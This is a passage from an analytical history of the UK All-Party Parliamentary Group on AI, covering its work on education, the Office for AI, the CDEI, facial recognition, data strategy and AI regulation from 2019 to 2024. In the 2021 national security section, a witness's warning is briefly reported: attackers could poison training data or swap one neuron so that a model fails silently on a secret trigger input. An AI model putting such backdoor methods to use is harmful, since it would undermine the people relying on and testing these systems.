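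Metcalfe (2019) drew on the session in *We must reshape the national education system to accommodate AI skills*, an article for The House magazine that July. He wrote that pupils need not all become skilled programmers, just as people can drive without knowing how to repair a car. But he argued that they would all need some idea of what AI could do and, more importantly, what it could not. The argument is a good one, but Margaret Boden had already made it in almost the same words in *Learning to Learn*, and Metcalfe does not credit her.

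He then named five problems in schooling that AI could tackle: teachers' excessive workload, one-size-fits-all teaching, the way schools assess pupils, education systems' failure to share what they learn, and low social mobility combined with uneven provision. He also listed the risks of bias and discrimination, poor understanding and adaptability, misuse of data, and access only for wealthier people. He concluded that the benefits "will far outweigh the downsides".

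Metcalfe writes that AI *has the potential* to solve the five problems, and then that its benefits *will* prevail, but he gives no figures or trials to support the second claim. Two of the risks he lists also count against the benefits. If mainly wealthier families get good AI tutoring, AI will reduce social mobility rather than improve it. If the software is biased, using it to assess pupils could make assessment less fair. The group had reached the same conclusion, in nearly the same words, after its first session in 2017, two years before it heard this evidence.

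The government was more careful. Six weeks before the article appeared, the schools minister Nick Gibb said in a written answer that he had seen "outstanding examples" of AI helping teachers, including with marking, but that its impact in the classroom was still "largely unevidenced" (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2019). When the group returned to education in November 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, its witnesses raised two risks missing from Metcalfe's list: plagiarism, and pupils relying on AI so much that they did not learn to think critically (APPG AI, 2023). MPs were still taking evidence on AI in education in July 2026 (House of Commons Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). Allison Gardner, who succeeded Metcalfe as co-chair of the group, sat in.

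Metcalfe was less confident about jobs. In *The UK must be prepared for the impact of AI*, an undated article from his time as chair, he described an "apocalyptic" school that feared mass unemployment and a "utopian" one that expected new industries and more humane work. He thought the truth was somewhere between them. He wanted citizens to know what was coming, have the skills to adapt and get support in finding new work, but he did not propose a policy for any of this.

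### Did the group help to create the Office for AI?

On 24 October 2018 Clement-Jones launched a 2,200-page survey of the British AI industry, profiling some 1,000 companies and 600 investors. Big Innovation Centre had produced it with the group and the consultancy Deep Knowledge Analytics. According to Your Thurrock's *MP Stephen Metcalfe backs AI ambitions*, the survey forecast that the UK could rank third in the world by 2020, behind the US and China, and that its AI industry could be worth £232 billion by 2030. Metcalfe said at the launch that government support did not have to be "a lot of money", because even a small amount would signal that the country was serious. Tom Gray of the software company Kainos thought the UK should learn from China, where central and local government supported AI with money and data.

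The launch is relevant here mainly because of a remark by Clement-Jones. *Strong state of artificial intelligence in the U.K.* (Sandle, 2018) quotes him describing a surge of British activity and citing examples that include the group's "excellent work" and the creation of the Office for AI. Big Innovation Centre reposted the article under a line crediting the group with "groundbreaking reports contributing to the establishment of the government office for AI", although Clement-Jones had only listed the two together and had not said that one contributed to the other.

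The order of events does not support the secretariat's claim. In October 2017 Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, published a review of the industry that the government had commissioned. The government's Industrial Strategy followed in late November. On 6 December, APPG AI's *Findings 2017* already listed the Office for AI, the AI Council and the CDEI as new bodies for the group's proposed minister to coordinate. The group was recommending how to manage institutions that the government had already decided to create. The government presented the *AI Sector Deal*, its 2018 agreement with industry that set out the plans for all three bodies, as a response to Hall and Pesenti.

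The group could still have had some influence before October 2017. Its 2018 brochure lists as members Greg Clark and Matt Hancock, the two cabinet ministers who put their names to the Sector Deal, and Margot James, the minister for digital policy. The list suggests that the group was well connected, but joining an APPG takes little effort, and the list does not show that any of the three attended a session or acted on what they heard there.

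The Office for AI was a small delivery body that supported the Council, which was meant to help the industry carry out the Sector Deal. Neither was a regulator. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) records that James told the Commons in November 2018 that the Council had recently launched under Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur. UKAuthority reported that in February 2024 the government stopped using the Office's name and treated it as an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

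### A minister, eight years later

The group's key recommendation, a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, took much longer. Viscount Camrose became the first minister with AI in his title in 2023, but he was a junior minister in DSIT and also responsible for intellectual property. Feryal Clark held a similar junior post after the 2024 election. Cliffipedia's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a mirror of Wikipedia, lists AI regulation, the AI Safety Institute, cybersecurity and digital public services among her duties. Kanishka Narayan took over AI, along with online safety, in September 2025. Hindustan Times' *Who is Kanishka Narayan?* (2026) is therefore wrong to call him the UK's first AI minister when he was promoted the following July.

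Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that the promotion made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and Narayan's post now spans the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The post is close to what the group had asked for eight and a half years earlier. His powers are less clear. Penketh explains in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will drive the overall strategy, with an adviser to the prime minister, but does not say whether it answers to Narayan. None of these accounts traces the post to the group.

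### Audits without powers

The CDEI never became the watchdog the group had wanted. On 5 February 2019, its chair, Roger Taylor, told a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing, with Metcalfe among the MPs, that "Our only powers, as currently structured, are to advise Government" (*Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). If a department refused to cooperate, the centre could only say so in public. It had £2.5 million for the year, and Taylor thought it would need more to do everything the public might reasonably expect of it.

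Taylor planned to examine auditing as part of a review of bias in algorithms. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, explained why that would be difficult without powers to demand information. When academics tried to review a police force's predictive software, the suppliers treated their algorithms as commercially sensitive, and the document the academics were given was almost entirely redacted. Taylor agreed that the centre would have to work with regulators that had such powers, such as the Information Commissioner. Jones had already tried and failed to give the centre a basis in law through the Data Protection Bill. The government still planned to give it one, and Taylor hoped for progress early in 2020, though he doubted that a legal basis would make "the blindest bit of difference" to the board's independence.

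Metcalfe declared his interest as the group's co-chair and asked how the centre would listen to the public. When Taylor mentioned digital methods, Metcalfe said that the people who would "shout the loudest" might not be digitally savvy. He also asked whether the various bodies studying AI would be better under one roof.

Taylor said the centre was meant to answer concerns raised by several organisations, naming the Lords committee on AI and the Royal Society but not the APPG. Ideas that Clement-Jones first heard at the group may still have reached the government through the Lords committee. The group also had a more direct link through its treasurer, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who sat on the centre's board.

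In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, by then a directorate of DSIT. *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* describes its role as developing tools and techniques for responsible adoption, which is quite different from holding companies to account. A year later ministers divided its work between the Government Digital Service and other parts of DSIT, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Auditing has since returned in another form. Penketh reports that in July 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a government-backed consortium to make AI auditing a recognised profession. The consortium may produce people qualified to audit AI, but it does not oblige any company to be audited.

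### Data trusts and the charter

The government took up data trusts, but for a different purpose. *Findings 2017* had proposed that they take charge of public awareness and trust. In the Sector Deal, the government promised to explore them as a way for organisations to share data under agreed rights and responsibilities. It went further in its June 2018 reply to the Lords committee, saying that the Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council would together create them. Working with the Office for AI, the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, ran three pilots, which ended in 2019. The national network of data trusts that the group had imagined does not seem to have followed.

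The group's proposal for a National Data Charter had less success. James promised a "digital charter", with the CDEI as a key pillar, but Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Margot James and Lee Rowley* shows that its aims were innovation, growth and safety online. The group had wanted rules on how organisations could use and reuse data, and a policy of releasing more of it. The government later produced a National Data Strategy, and in April 2021 the group asked it to define a "tangible outcome" for the strategy (APPG AI, 2021).

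## 2020 to 2024: facial recognition, data and the regulation of AI

By 2020 the group's main publication was the Parliamentary Brief, which covers one evidence session on one policy question. The rapporteur's recommendations often differ from the witnesses' evidence, and readers can compare the two because each brief prints the witnesses' statements after the recommendations.

### Faces and emotions, June 2020

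On 8 June 2020 Metcalfe and Clement-Jones chaired an online session on how regulation could protect people from software that analyses their faces. Big Innovation Centre's *Face and Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2020) contains statements from seven witnesses about three technologies that are easy to confuse:

- **Verification** checks a claim about identity. The software compares a person's face with one trusted image, such as a passport photo.
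- **Identification**, usually called facial recognition, compares a face with a database to find out whose it is. Live facial recognition does this in real time with camera images of everyone who passes.
- **Emotion recognition**, or affect recognition, infers what people feel from their expressions, voice, movements or pulse.

Nadia Bianchi-Berthouze and Temitayo Olugbade, who study emotion recognition at University College London, explained why nobody can test the technology like a passport check. Developers train these systems on recordings labelled with emotions, but each label is an interpretation by an observer or the person recorded, so there is no objective truth to compare the output with. The researchers wanted developers to record the context, use everyday expressions instead of stereotyped ones, and treat every result as an inference. They still saw uses for the technology, such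 as detecting when factory workers are stressed or confused so that a machine can offer help. They expected employers to tell staff about this but did not mention a right to refuse.

Matt Celuszak's company, Element Human, had built emotion recognition software for businesses. He considered this technology less risky than identification because it informs a person who makes the final decision, whereas identification systems make the decision automatically. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because police officers also decide what to do after a match, and in the German credit case that Sandra Wachter described to the group in 2017, the bank's employee merely passed on the algorithm's score.

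Andrew Bud, whose company iProov sells face verification, asked regulators not to confuse it with identification. iProov's users start the process themselves, see their own face on the screen, consent, and gain access to a service such as NHS Login. People scanned by a surveillance camera may get neither a choice nor a benefit. Bud was right that the two uses raise different problems, and that European data law normally requires consent for verification. But he also said that secure enrolment from home was impossible in practice without face verification. If so, people who need the service may have little real choice about consenting.

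### Accuracy and legitimacy

The other three witnesses were mainly concerned with surveillance. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, had found at least 11 local police forces in Europe using software to analyse camera footage. None of the suppliers or cities his group contacted had audited the results for discrimination. One supplier argued that its software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Spielkamp replied that machine learning finds patterns its programmers never specified. For example, Google's image-labelling service had labelled a hand-held thermometer a "tool" when the hand was light-skinned and a "gun" when it was dark-skinned.

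The rapporteur, Désirée Remmert, cited Spielkamp as reporting that these forces used live facial recognition, but his statement instead describes software that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as theft or driving in a bus lane. In Mannheim, the software analysed body movements.

Spielkamp's main argument applied even to facial recognition that made no errors. He asked the group to imagine a system that identified everyone in a high street perfectly. A government could use it to single out members of an ethnic group, and its accuracy would make that easier. Someone would still have to decide whether its purpose was legitimate, and whether preventing crime was worth that much surveillance.

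Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics argued that the institutions using facial recognition also produce errors. She cited trials in London in which only 8 of 42 identifications were correct and the police watchlists were out of date. She said that if officers already treat black people as suspects, the technology will spread that practice, and attempts to fix the software alone are "simply doomed to fail". Her mostly non-technical remedies included stopping racial profiling, correcting flawed criminal records, and asking the public whether such surveillance was needed.

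Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that "the case to ban live facial recognition is overwhelming". She said that it had misidentified more than 3,000 people in Britain, and that it reversed the presumption of innocence by making everyone in a public place pass an identity check. She had watched four plainclothes officers stop a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform after a false match and demand his fingerprints. She accepted that police could use facial recognition in forensic work, under rules like those for fingerprints and DNA.

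### A framework built on better data

Remmert concluded that existing law left gaps and called for a regulatory framework and an oversight body. The framework would require representative training data, regular audits, rules on storing biometric data, and openness about where organisations used the technology. The oversight body would certify that a system worked and that its operator handled data correctly. Public authorities would check that the system was used lawfully. Remmert also suggested assessing the technology's effect on fundamental rights and holding a public conversation about surveillance.

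These proposals would help with some of the problems the witnesses described. Audits might have exposed the failures that Spielkamp's suppliers would not discuss, and better training data should reduce false matches. But Remmert wrote that fair use was "mostly depending on the quality of their training data" and on interpreting results in context. This does not answer Spielkamp or Gangadharan. Better data would make the system Spielkamp imagined more effective without making its purpose more legitimate, and it would not correct a watchlist or change whom officers choose to stop. Remmert quoted both witnesses and warned that the technology could compound injustice in a flawed system, but the proposed body would have no stated power to refuse accurate but unjustified uses.

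Carlo's call for a ban appears only in her statement at the back of the brief, and the overview does not discuss it. The recommendations also do not include the temporary moratorium that Spielkamp had listed as an option.

*Face and emotion recognition deployment must guarantee data protection*, a web summary by the group's secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, recommends keeping a person "in the loop" to ensure that data is free of bias. A person may catch some mistakes but cannot guarantee unbiased data. Bianchi-Berthouze and Olugbade had explained that the labels in emotion data are themselves human interpretations.

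### Live facial recognition, October 2021

The group returned to the subject on 11 October 2021, this time as a question of national security. Clement-Jones chaired alone because Metcalfe had sent apologies. No civil liberties organisation gave evidence, and three of the six witnesses came from the group's sponsors.

Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police, described how the force used facial recognition. Cameras compare the faces of people in a marked zone with a watchlist. If the software finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who decides what to do. If it finds none, it deletes the biometric data at once. She said this could help find wanted offenders, missing children and terrorists travelling on false papers. She wanted a code of practice for new police technology in general, so that the public could predict how forces would use it.

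The other evidence in Big Innovation Centre's *National Security* (2021) concerned weaknesses in the software and the law. Ivan Tyukin, a mathematician at Leicester, warned that attackers could corrupt training data or replace a single artificial neuron to make a system fail on an input known only to them. The system would otherwise work normally, so ordinary tests might not reveal the fault. Pauline Norstrom of the British Security Industry Association said that private owners ran most of the cameras in publicly accessible places, and that many of these cameras already had live facial recognition, though it was switched off. John Buyers, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke, counted nine statutes and five regulators that might apply, depending on who used the technology and where. His firm's advice had led one company to pause its plans for shops without tills.

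Remmert recommended protection for training data and models, an ethical code for developers, accountability for errors, and consistent rules for public and private users. She also wanted regulation to encourage public trust and "willingness to cooperate". That assumes people ought to accept the technology, which Spielkamp and Carlo had disputed a year earlier. Remmert left out Chiswick's code of practice and the security industry's request for separate legislation on live facial recognition. Oddly, the group's brief was less specific about the law than the police and the industry were.

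Chiswick told the group that police had a legal basis in common law, and cited the *Bridges* case, brought against South Wales Police. Her statement does not mention that the Court of Appeal had ruled against that force in August 2020. The court found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check the software for racial and sexual bias.

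Parliament had still not passed an Act specifically on police use of facial recognition when the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. Forces instead rely on their common-law powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law.

### The data and AI strategies

In January 2021 the group considered the government's National Data Strategy, published in September 2020. Big Innovation Centre's *Data Governance in the Post-Brexit Era* (2021), which followed in April, recommends a clearer goal, money for the public bodies that collect and share data, and guidance for particular sectors. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute wanted the government to experiment with data trusts, cooperatives and unions, but warned that they might fail or cause unforeseen harm. The brief includes both her proposal and her warning. It treats data trusts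 as a way to govern data, which made more sense than the group's 2017 idea of using them to raise public awareness.

Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics objected that the strategy seemed to give oversight to the CDEI, the Open Data Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which he thought all had reasons to encourage the use of data. He questioned how well they would handle cases that called for restricting it. Tennison worked for one of these bodies, and another witness, Adrian Weller, for the other two. Remmert's recommendations do not mention Whitley's objection.

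Whitley also asked how anyone would judge whether the strategy had worked. It had four "pillars": foundations, skills, availability and responsibility. He asked which pillar had failed when an algorithm adjusted A-level grades in 2020, and whether the problem was poor data, unskilled analysts, or analysts who did not question their results. If the pillars could not explain a well-known failure, they would be little use for measuring success.

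Metcalfe chaired the session on the National AI Strategy on 14 March 2022, and votes kept Clement-Jones in the Lords for most of it. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) makes six recommendations, on skills, diversity, coordination between departments, standards, research funding and data. Michael Wooldridge, who had given evidence at the group's first session, said that skills were still the most important gap and that the best researchers could earn ten times a university salary in industry. He linked the shortage to schools, because leading universities favour applicants with A-level further maths, which many state schools do not teach. He said that only 37 black students in the country had got the top grade in that subject in 2016.

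Wendy Hall, who co-wrote the 2017 review of the AI industry, said that the government had tried to widen access by funding scholarships for master's courses that took people from other subjects into AI, and that women had received 76% of them. Her maxim was that "if it isn't diverse, then it isn't ethical". A diverse team may notice harms that others miss, but diversity alone cannot make a harmful use acceptable.

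The new rapporteur, George Farrer, wrote that "self-regulation does not work with AI". Wooldridge had said only that it was not working "in a number of areas". He also disliked the European Union's draft law, which he thought regulated the technology instead of its uses, although the draft set most of its obligations according to use. Scott Steedman of the British Standards Institution, a sponsor, wanted as little regulation as possible, supported by standards that industry, consumers and academics had agreed. Farrer's recommendation combines their views but leaves open what the law should require.

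### Regulation after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the discussion. At the session on industrial policy on 15 May 2023, Joanna Shields, head of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, said that the developers of large language models could not fully explain some of the behaviour that emerged in them. She said companies had nevertheless released the models to the public, making people part of "a vast social experiment". Shields feared that a handful of corporations would determine the future while governments looked on, and wanted Britain to lead an international effort to set common rules.

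Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, had opened the session with a list of investments, including £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He rejected the description of the government's approach to regulation as "light touch". Big Innovation Centre's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes seven recommendations. The first is a common regulatory framework with "guardrails", and the others include tax breaks and grants for start-ups, more training, public education, and help for regions slow to adopt AI. Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, had gone further and asked for a statutory basis for the government's AI principles, but this is not among the seven recommendations.

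Those principles came from the AI White Paper of March 2023. The government proposed that existing regulators apply five of them: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. It planned no new regulator or law. When the group discussed the plan on 13 June, most witnesses liked the principles but doubted that they would work as proposed.

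David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute said the five principles did not have equal legal force. A regulator could enforce fairness through the Equality Act, and safety through many existing laws, but transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable legal basis. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, pointed to gaps between regulators. If software unfairly rejected a job applicant, for example, there was no recruitment regulator to take responsibility. Even where a regulator existed, it might lack the power to make a company open its system to an audit.

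In his evidence, Roger Taylor, the former chair of the CDEI, agreed with the government's aims and opposed hasty legislation, but called the plan "worse than useless". He argued that rules work when people know whether they are complying, but that regulators without enough money or expertise would issue vague guidance. Responsible companies would then hold back for fear of breaking it, and less responsible ones would take their place. This argument is strong because it does not depend on wanting stricter rules, since vague ones could damage growth as well as safety. Sulabh Soral of Deloitte supported the White Paper, but even he reported his colleagues' view that regulators would not coordinate unless the law obliged them to.

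Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) makes six recommendations. Farrer asked the government to vary rules by context, fund regulators properly, align with other countries, consult widely, turn the principles into practical guidance and "enforceable laws", and regulate commercial systems such as ChatGPT robustly. This was the clearest call for binding rules in any of the briefs on AI policy, but Farrer did not say what the laws should cover or who should enforce them. The Institute of Directors had asked in a written submission for a dedicated AI regulator.

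Farrer also reported a poll of the group's online community, in which 54% agreed that the White Paper struck the right balance. He did not give the number of respondents, but every percentage in the poll is consistent with 28.

### The most capable models

The group therefore heard about risks from the most capable models, though mostly in passing. Antony Walker of the trade body techUK said the White Paper was already behind the debate on foundation models. He wanted the government to separate immediate problems, such as deepfakes and bias, from long-term risks that were hypothetical but "incredibly serious". Bennett wanted oversight to begin while companies were developing a model, before other businesses built products on it. Leslie proposed making the producers of large models legally responsible for their outputs. The Institute of Directors based its case for a new regulator partly on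 warnings from AI experts that the technology could threaten humanity.

None of the six recommendations mentions such a threat. The risks they name are surveillance and a "post-truth" environment. Miles Brundage had asked the group in 2017 for research on the safety of advanced systems, but six years later such research was still not among the group's main requests.

The subject came up again on 26 February 2024, when Metcalfe chaired a meeting with the technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, about the government's response to its consultation on the White Paper. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what future rules for the most capable models would look like. Bhatti referred him to the published response, and warned that the government would not "stand idly by" if developers withdrew from voluntary testing. By contrast, Leslie worried that the debate had narrowed over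 the previous six months to AI safety, at the expense of other problems. He wanted organisations to have strict duties of transparency and accountability, which he thought would not restrict technical innovation.

Bhatti accepted that binding measures would eventually be necessary, but said "that time is not now", because acting early could derail innovation. Meanwhile, the government offered regulators £10 million and asked them to set out their plans by the end of April. Webster argued from BT's experience as a customer that voluntary openness was not working. She said suppliers trying to sell AI to BT struggled to answer basic questions about their own systems, and smaller buyers would find it even harder to get answers. She asked for mandatory reporting and a duty to report incidents. APPG AI published the exchange as an edited transcript, without recommendations of its own.

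### Two co-chairs, two emphases

At that meeting Clement-Jones asked Bhatti how the government could "possibly rely on a voluntary system" in which regulators had no real enforcement power. His position had hardened since 2017, when he proposed a voluntary ethical framework for companies and wanted legislation mainly on liability. By June 2023, as Leslie told the group, Clement-Jones had also introduced a bill in the Lords that would require public authorities to assess the impact of their algorithms and keep records of how they worked.

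Metcalfe thought many people did not realise how fast AI was changing the world, and he worried about false information before the coming election. Because malicious users might ignore any regulation, he asked whether some body should act as a "buffer and filter", checking that information was what it appeared to be. He did not say who would run it or how it would avoid becoming a censor. His earlier articles also discussed preparing citizens for AI, as well as its benefits in schools, but did not call for a general law on AI.

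The co-chairs' positions are compatible, since a country can both educate its citizens and regulate companies. But only Clement-Jones was pressing the minister for compulsory rules, so his view cannot be attributed to Metcalfe or the group.

### Sector sessions and a new co-chair

The group also planned sessions on AI in particular sectors. Its 2023-24 programme listed education for September 2023, health for November, and finance and law for the following March, with a warning that dates might change. The education session took place in November. Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant referred to the health session when he met Bhatti, which shows that it also went ahead. Cognizant had told the group how the United Arab Emirates used AI in remote healthcare, and Mahandru wanted the British government to lead by adopting AI in its own services. The listing for finance and law is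 only a plan, and includes questions about who would benefit from AI in banking and whether clients would prefer law firms that used it.

Metcalfe lost his seat at the general election in July 2024. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP first elected that month who had previously worked on AI ethics, succeeded him as co-chair alongside Clement-Jones. The programme she inherited returned to two of the group's oldest subjects, with a session on the classroom of the future listed for 14 October and a second "What is AI?" session planned for November.
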